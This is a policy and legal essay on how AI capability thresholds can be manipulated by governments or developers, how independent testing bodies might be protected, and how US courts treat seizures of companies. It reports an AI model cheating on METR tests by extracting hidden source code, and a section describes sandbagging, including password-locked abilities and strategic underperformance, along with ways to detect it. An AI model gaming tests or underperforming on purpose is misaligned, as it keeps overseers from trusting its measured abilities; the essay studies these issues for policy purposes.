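Next, the testers need a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that changing the harness changed scores on a popular coding test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. On a simple multiple-choice test, one model's average score ranged only from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings, and that variation could have been chance. Testers therefore have the most discretion when a model acts on its own over many steps, as it would have to in a test of serious hacking.

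Testers also decide how hard to try to bring out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one part of elicitation by varying how many tokens, or small chunks of text, a model could use on each hacking task. For the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of task they could reliably complete from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. If the law set the threshold at 8 hours, the token limit would decide whether these models crossed it. A generous limit is fair, because a well-funded attacker could use as many tokens. On a health benchmark, though, extra tokens stopped helping fairly early.

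Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder. Testing these versions makes sense if the concern is that someone will steal the weights and remove the safeguards, but it shows much less about what an ordinary customer could do. A minister who cited a score from such a version as evidence that the public product was dangerous would be overstating a real result.

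The pass mark also leaves room for judgment, because a minister could defend using either the model's success rate per attempt or its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts fails a 50% pass mark on the first measure. But one break-in may be all an attacker needs, and if the attempts are independent, the same model has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

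Finally, officials decide how to describe the result and how much of it to publish. When CAISI's parent agency, NIST, released an earlier DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models, accuses the agency of turning its results into a security scare, which he presents as his own opinion. He took his facts and data from the agency's report, so the dispute was mostly about the framing.

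### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 24-hour threshold

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tried on the same harness (METR 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

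| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over a 24-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

No law uses a 24-hour threshold, but if one did, an official could wait for the results, pick the scoring rule that gave the answer they wanted and still quote METR accurately. Each rule has some justification. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems right. But finding a way around a test's restrictions is also a skill, and someone who guards a power grid may worry about it more than about ordinary programming. That is a reason to count the attempt as a success. Leaving these attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with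 no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

Even the standard rule doesn't settle the question, because its interval of 5 to 40 hours extends well to either side of 24. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement.

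METR published all three figures, so readers can see how much the rule matters. It also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change any of METR's conclusions.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's creators tested the model on two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI to also preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. If the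 pass mark were 80%, the choice of harness would determine whether Astra passed.

The games are harmless, but an official could use them as evidence. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence partly in terms of human performance, so a regulator applying that definition might well cite a benchmark that compares models with people. ARC Prize itself says it is not claiming Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

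The results also varied with how much reasoning the testers let the model do, so an official could pick from a dozen genuine scores for one model. On the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. On the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none".

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it has a point, because its own products use those settings.

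According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. A government worried about attackers has good reason to look at the higher score, since attackers would use the best tools they could get. But before treating one developer as unusually dangerous, it should test rivals' models under equally favorable conditions.

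People can distort a capability comparison without meaning to. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

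### Testing until an alarm goes off

A government could also get the finding it wanted by running many tests. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting danger when a model is below the threshold. If an agency runs 20 independent tests on such a model, the chance that all of them come back clean is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

The agency could then announce the alarm and say nothing about the other 19 tests. An outsider would think the result had only a 5% chance of happening by accident. Real tests often overlap, so the chance of a false alarm would usually be lower than 64%. But even an honest agency that tests dozens of models should expect some false alarms.

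A sensible precaution is to repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new tasks. If the two tests are independent, a safe model would fail both only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds would fall to about 5%. But the agency would also miss more dangerous models. If each test caught 90% of them, requiring two alarms would catch only 81%. Repeating the test also would not correct an error that both versions share.

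### Which triggers are easiest to bend?

A legislature can limit this discretion by choosing a different kind of trigger. The table lists six kinds, from hardest to easiest to manipulate. The order is a judgment based on how each works, and the last two places are particularly debatable.

| Trigger | Easiest way to bend it | How well it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute or cost | Argue about what counts toward the total | Poorly |
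| Harm already done | Blame the model for what people did | Well, but too late |
| Public benchmark | Choose the harness, token limit or pass mark | Unevenly |
| Dangerous capability judged by experts | Choose the experts and the targets | Fairly well |
| "Cannot rule out" finding | Stop testing early | Catches danger early, along with many safe models |
| Classified evaluation | Any of the above, in secret | Possibly well, but outsiders cannot check |

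Training compute is the hardest measure to fake because a large run leaves records of chips, electricity and payments. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in President Biden's reporting order. Cost is a little easier to manipulate because cloud prices vary and someone has to decide which to use. But neither measure tracks danger closely. The jump from 2 hours to 14 in AISI's research came entirely from computing used after training, which a training threshold does not count.

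Deaths and financial losses also leave records, so a large disaster would be difficult to invent, but it is easier to exaggerate the model's part in a real one. If a bomber had asked a chatbot a few questions, an official could call the attack AI-enabled even if a library book would have been just as useful. Vaguely defined incidents, like most of those on the AI Kill Switch Act's list, are even easier to exaggerate. The bigger problem is that a government that waits for a catastrophe before acting is too late to prevent it.

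Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but a model may have seen the answers during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company worried about this kind of contamination and built an internal version from 20 more recent flaws. The new version is probably a better test, but outsiders cannot easily rerun it.

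Expert assessments can come much closer to the real danger. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. These results helped persuade OpenAI on September 1 that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's finding is fairly credible because the company had commercial reasons to read this definition narrowly. But the definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and a minister who wanted control of the company would have reasons to read it broadly.

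Less than a month earlier, on August 7, OpenAI had reported a much weaker finding. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and it tightened its monitoring. By its own later account, this caution was justified.

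"Cannot rule out" is a good standard for a company deciding on its own precautions, but a poor one for giving a government power over a company, because weaker testing makes the finding easier to reach. An agency that had run no tests could truthfully say that it could not rule anything out. The developer would have to prove that its model lacked an ability, while the agency decided how much proof was enough. The standard might justify a short pause for more testing, but it is hard to see why uncertainty about a model should give the government a right to use it.

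Classified evaluations are the easiest to bend because a developer may not be able to see or challenge the evidence. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order gives the government no power to seize anything. It sets up a voluntary program in which developers give officials access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it says that nothing in that program authorizes mandatory licensing.

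Even so, the program shows how much a government can keep secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. According to TNW, the White House finished the framework by its August deadline and had shown a draft to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but would not publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The NSA's deputy director also did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

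Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing the benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there is not much to hide yet, because officials are still learning how to evaluate these models. But Hickok also objects that outsiders cannot know how consistently the government applies its threshold, so they cannot detect selective enforcement. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about the order's provision that officials help choose which outside partners get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes him warning of "potential weaponization" against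 companies in conflict with the administration.

The government could publish the threshold without publishing the test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on properties such as encryption strength and secret assessment methods. She suggests starting with a public screen based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review, and following it with classified testing. Two stages would also ease the conflict between the top of the table and the middle. Compute is hard to manipulate but a poor guide to danger, so a law could use it to decide which models to test, and require evidence of a dangerous capability before the government did anything more.

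### When the score is too low

Developers can bend measurements too, usually downward when the capability is dangerous. A company could submit its model with a weak harness, a small token limit and all its safeguards on. It could also run the test many times and report only the lowest score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier METR research that found differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks.

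Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. One technique is to train the model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A model might also underperform without being trained to. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which some leading models did this strategically.

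Psychologists can catch people who fake memory loss by giving them a multiple-choice test. If each question has four possible answers, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favor a particular position in the list rather than avoid the correct answers, which can leave a score too close to chance for the check to detect anything. Testers could look for the lopsided pattern of answers instead, but a more capable model might learn to imitate honest guessing.

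Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a real problem, but a government could also use it as a pretext. It could treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous and a low score as proof that the model is hiding something, so no result would clear the developer. An official who alleges sandbagging should therefore have to produce evidence of it. Testers might find records of the model reasoning about failing on purpose, or might restore the missing ability with a little extra training. Earlier work cited in *Below-Chance Blindness* recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model. If several such attempts find nothing, a low score should count in the developer's favor.

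### Making a measurement harder to bend

The most useful protection is to commit to the rules before the test, including the tasks, harness, token limit, treatment of cheating, pass mark and number of tests the agency will run. METR already had a standard rule for cheating when it tested Sol, so an official bound by that rule would have had to use the 11.3-hour estimate.

An agency could do this even with a classified test. Before the test, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the rules, a short code calculated from the document that doesn't reveal its contents. A judge with a security clearance could later recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the rules after seeing the score. The rules would still need regular updates because scores rose so much between Sol and Astra, but the agency should make those updates before it tests the next model.

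Rerunning a test is a good way to expose invented or inflated scores. Epoch AI reran a set of difficult science questions on leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and its results closely matched most developers' own figures. But a second team that uses the same harness and token limit will repeat any bias those choices introduce, so it should repeat the original test exactly and then run one of its own design. Whether that team should be independent of the government is a separate question.

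Detailed logs can show why a model passed or failed, for example because testers left a password in a file or because the model cheated. They can also expose technical faults. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting the models returned errors or cut-off answers, which lowered the scores. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists log analysis among the institute's methods, along with a set procedure for elicitation experiments. The public version of the logs might need cuts for security, but the developer should normally get the full version because it is best placed to spot a mistake.

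Agencies should also report error margins, and the law should specify how to use them. One option is to treat a threshold as crossed only if the whole confidence interval lies above it. With a 24-hour threshold, neither the estimate under METR's standard rule nor the one without the cheating attempts would then justify a finding against Sol, because both intervals begin below 24 hours.

A developer that wanted to avoid a finding could exploit this rule by limiting the testers' access, because a small or badly designed test gives a wide interval. AISI is working on a partial solution, "minimum informative budgets," in which testers keep raising the token limit until the model stops reaching harder tasks. A law could require this kind of testing before anyone relied on the result, and could stop a developer from releasing its model until it gave the testers enough access to finish.

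## Could an independent technical body decide whether a threshold was crossed?

A second testing team helps only if the official who wants a particular result doesn't also control it. How much an independent body could prevent depends on the legal force of its opinion.

Suppose a law lets a minister take over any AI model that can break into a defended electricity network. If the technical body only advises, it reports whether a model can do this, and the minister may ignore the report. If it certifies, the minister cannot take over the model until the body finds that it crossed the threshold. If it holds a veto, the minister decides whether the model crossed the threshold, and that decision stands unless the body overturns it.

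A minister who needs the body to certify that a threshold was crossed gets no power if most of its seats are empty and it can't make findings. If the body only had a veto, it couldn't block anything in that state, so a minister who expected a veto would have a reason to leave the seats empty. The weakness of certification is that a developer could escape the trigger by stalling the testers.

A certifying body would catch an invented score and most exaggerated ones, and it could expose selective enforcement if it had to test rivals on equal terms. But even a perfect body could not stop a minister from using a real danger as an excuse, unless the law also required it to identify the mildest measure that would remove the danger. In the protester example, it would have found that stopping the model was enough.

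### What independence requires

A technical body is independent if people who dislike its findings can't easily change them. That depends on who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who funds it, and whether it can examine models and publish results without anyone's permission. The existing bodies each fall short in at least one of these respects.

| Body | Who controls its leadership | Who pays | Access to models | Publication |
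|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISI) | The administration | US taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | Stopped in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | British taxpayers | Mostly voluntary | Active, but ministers could stop it |
| METR | Its own board | Mainly donors | Voluntary | Active, with limits on confidential material |
| California's verifiers | Private owners, but the state can withdraw their status | Possibly the company under review | By contract | No general duty to publish audit results |

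CAISI has lost two directors since April 2026. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity for the job (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Burns held the job for four days. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, which the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

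A government can reasonably worry about a director who would test his former employer's models. But Burns had sold or given up his stake in Anthropic, and he could have left decisions about the company to a deputy.

The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has since stopped publishing its research. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claims that White House officials ordered the halt, but an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirms only that publication stopped. The AP story adds that the center still had no permanent director in November and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's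 budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Two former officials told the AP that the center's ties to the White House had recently grown closer, and that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more prominence and money, which it needs. But in another dispute like the one with Anthropic, the staff running the tests would report to the officials who want the results.

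The British institute is better funded, and an American president can't dismiss its staff. But an order like the June export controls, which covered foreign nationals, could stop British testers from examining an American model just when the US government was making claims about it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 is not an independent technical body. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's background is in law, finance and security. One of his three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the supply chain risk designation, is also a member, according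 to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on policy, and there is no sign that anyone has asked it to decide whether a particular model crossed a threshold. Political appointees are a normal choice for policy work. But the Force's advice could influence who does the testing, and Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies, which Clayton oversees, want a larger role in evaluating models.

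### When developers control the testers

A body that is protected from government pressure may still be too close to the companies, which usually want models to score low on dangerous capabilities, though they might make an exception for a rival's model.

OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and METR used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to investigate it, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Nothing suggests that this changed METR's conclusions, but an investigator that needs a company's computing credits and permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

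California is trying to set standards for private testers. *SB 813*, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organization may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. An audit would count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system but wouldn't settle the case, so these organizations would be closer to advisers than certifiers.

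Starting in 2029, a companion law, *AB 1405*, will bar unregistered people from selling certain AI audits. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended this ban for 12 months afterward, but the summary of the enacted version doesn't mention the extension. An auditor who wants a job at the company could perhaps wait until the audit is over.

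A ban on paying for results also doesn't stop an auditor from wanting repeat business. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year.

There is good evidence that a different payment system can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers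 could pay into a common fund for auditors. Random assignment would be harder, though, because few organizations can test a leading model and many of the people qualified to do so have worked for a developer.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. That month six companies also promised audits and third-party evaluations in a voluntary accord signed at the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see training records and failed tests that outsiders would not. If a government announced a false score, they might be the only people outside both the company and the government who knew it was false, so their contracts should let them say so. But a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise, and evaluators who work beside its engineers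 for a year may come to share the engineers' view of the risks.

The state could misuse its control over auditors too. Under SB 813, the California agency will write procedures for ending an organization's designation. One ground it must consider is conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the organization's integrity or competence. This is a sensible way to remove a bad auditor, but an official could also use it against one whose findings were inconvenient.

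### How the European Union does it

The EU's AI Act has a more formal procedure for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". It works as follows:

1. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk category.
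2. The developer can argue in its notification that this model is an exception because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands.
3. The Commission can also designate a model that hasn't reached the compute threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.
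4. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The scientific panel can issue alerts, but its role is advisory. The Commission can designate a model without an alert, and it may decline to act on one. It also selects the panel's members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel is therefore better protected from companies than from the Commission, and it would be more useful if the Commission ignored a danger than if it exaggerated one.

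The developer has a right to rebut, but it has to convince the same institution that would otherwise classify its model that the model is an exception. Six months is also a long wait, because a model can be outdated by then.

This is tolerable mainly because the finding gives the Commission no right to use a developer's model. The Commission also has no army or secret police that would want to use one. A developer in the category must test its model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. If it breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If a national government borrowed the procedure and added a power to take the weights, the same advisory panel would be far too weak.

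### When experts got in the way

UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing for war. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. He also said documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his team needed months more. The United States and its allies invaded on March 20, and American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

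The inspectors had access to Iraqi sites and could report publicly, and Washington could not dismiss them on its own. But their findings were only advice to the US government. American officials had some reason to doubt them, since the IAEA had missed a secret Iraqi nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. The reports probably helped persuade some governments not to support the invasion, and Washington dropped its attempt to get another UN resolution.

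International officials can also lose their jobs. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, head of the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty. Washington accused him of mismanagement. More than a year later, after the invasion of Iraq, an international tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful.

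Argentina's government went further and altered its official inflation figures. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics office and had resisted political pressure over the figures. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and estimated that inflation averaged about 20% a year between late 2007 and early 2011, while the official index showed about 8%. The lower figure saved the government money on bonds whose payments rose with inflation.

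In 2011 Argentina's government began fining private economists who published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress then used their parliamentary immunity to publish an average of those estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, but reliable figures returned only after a new government took office in December 2015. Outsiders could expose the manipulation because anyone can check prices in shops. They could not check a false claim about an AI model this way if the government held the only copy.

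In the American case, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak July hiring on August 1, 2025, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Large revisions are normal when employers send in late data, and the commissioner doesn't calculate the estimates herself.

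The bureau's career staff kept producing the statistics under an acting head, and Trump withdrew his first choice of replacement after widespread criticism. This was a much better outcome than Argentina's. But McEntarfer's four-year term didn't protect her, because the law let the president remove her before it ended. The head of an AI testing agency could expect similar pressure over a finding that mattered far more to the president than one month's jobs figures.

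### Can Congress protect the experts?

For 90 years, Congress could create some commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ended this on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump could fire Federal Trade Commission member Rebecca Slaughter without such a reason. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection.

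The majority held that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, and that an agency uses this power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that this includes issuing rules, judging cases within the agency and suing in court. An AI commission that could order developers to stop training would almost certainly be using executive power. A body that only tested models would have a better argument that it wasn't, but the Court did not define the limits of executive power.

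In a separate case that day, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. According to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had not let her argue her case. It also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The Court left open how much protection Congress can give lower-ranking officials, who might include the people running the tests.

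Congress could place the experts in the legislative branch. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may create "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office already audits federal programs for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term. A similar office could test AI models and publish its advice if a law gave it access to them.

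It is less clear that such an office could certify that a threshold had been crossed. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of the Government Accountability Office decide how much the president had to cut from the budget, because only Congress could remove him. A certifying body would be meaningfully different because it would withhold a power from the president without telling him how to use it, but the president's lawyers would surely cite that case.

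Older law offers some support for a private certifier. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the agriculture secretary impose inspection rules on a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. So Congress can sometimes make an official's power depend on approval from outside the government. It is uncertain whether today's Court would accept this for national security, and the certifier would still need protection from the developers.

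The safest legal option may be a certifying board in the executive branch, with rules that make firing its members useless. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum and a supermajority vote. Suppose a board has seven Senate-confirmed members and needs five votes to certify that a model crossed the threshold. If the president fires four who disagree with him, the remaining three can't certify anything, so he gains no power over the developer. If the board had a veto instead, firing those four would let him act against the developer.

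The president would need the Senate to confirm at least two replacements, because the main law on temporary appointments doesn't cover members of independent boards. A loyal Senate might confirm them, but usually not within days. Everyone would also see that the president was replacing the experts because he didn't like their answer.

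## Would a court look behind a technical finding of danger?

A developer would sue if a president seized it without the certificate a law required, or under a law that required none. A US court could ask whether any statute permitted the seizure, whether the evidence supported the finding of danger, and whether the danger was the government's real reason. Judges are most comfortable with the first question because they can answer it without second-guessing intelligence officers or inferring a president's motives.

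### Did a statute permit the seizure?

The leading case arose from the government's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, hours before a national strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

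In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black (1952) summarized the government's position that President Truman had found he had to act to avert a "national catastrophe". The Court never decided whether the catastrophe was real. It held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had none. The Selective Service Act and a part of the Defense Production Act that Congress later repealed did let him take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

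The other five justices in the majority each wrote a separate opinion, as Annenberg Classroom lists them. Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's, which sorts a president's actions by what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight" and has to rely on his own constitutional powers. In the text in Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Jackson expects the outcome to depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on legal theory.
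- If the action goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is at its lowest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power and denies Congress any say in it.

The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951* notes that Jackson put the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had set procedures for taking property and Truman had not followed them. Seizing an AI developer without a statute would probably fall into the same category, since Congress deliberately gave up the requisition power that would have covered it. A government lawyer would answer that Congress has never considered seizing an AI developer, which would put the president in Jackson's "zone of twilight" instead.

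A real emergency would help the government's argument. The encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that two of the justices who voted against Truman left room for presidential action in a graver case. Harold Burton withheld judgment on an "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and Tom Clark accepted that a president has extensive authority in a grave national emergency. A model about to shut down the power grid is closer to what they had in mind than the steel strike Truman was trying to prevent.

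A president would more likely claim that an existing emergency law, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, already covered the seizure. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes mainly from abroad, the Act lets him block, regulate or "direct and compel" dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest. Several leading AI developers have foreign shareholders. But Congress put the power to confiscate property in a separate clause, which covers only foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. Congress probably would not have written that clause if the rest of the Act already allowed confiscation.

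The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* is the best guide to how today's justices would read such a claim. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, six justices held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that the president was relying on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation", that were separated by 16 others.

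As in the steel case, the Court did not ask whether the emergencies were real. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) says that Trump in practice used the tariffs to pressure other countries over foreign policy. The companies that sued did not have to prove that. A developer could likewise defeat a seizure without proving it was pretextual, as long as no statute allowed the seizure.

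In the tariff ruling, Roberts also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly before the executive can claim a power of great economic or political importance, and he wrote that emergency laws are no exception. Only two other justices joined that part, so there was no majority for requiring especially clear wording in emergency laws. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case. A president who tried to take over a company under the word "regulate" would still have trouble persuading either group.

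All of this protects a developer only while Congress has not authorized a seizure. A statute that allowed seizure once a model crossed a capability threshold would move the president from the weakest of Jackson's categories of presidential power to the strongest. Truman had a finding of danger but no statute authorizing the seizure. A president with both would be much harder to stop, and the developer would have to challenge the evidence for the finding or the motive behind it.

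### Did the evidence support the finding?

Courts usually accept the government's judgment on national security instead of forming their own. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job because the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not reconsider the denial, since predicting who might betray secrets was the Navy's job. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), five of the nine justices upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, although Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign. The majority asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated security purpose.

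A government would describe a finding about an AI model as the same kind of prediction, and might ask for extra deference. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the July hearing in California, reports the government's lawyer arguing that an AI model is not like a rifle, which the army can take apart to check that it meets the specifications. The argument has some merit, but it also weakens the government's evidence, because if officials cannot see inside a model, a judge has less reason to trust their prediction of what it will do.

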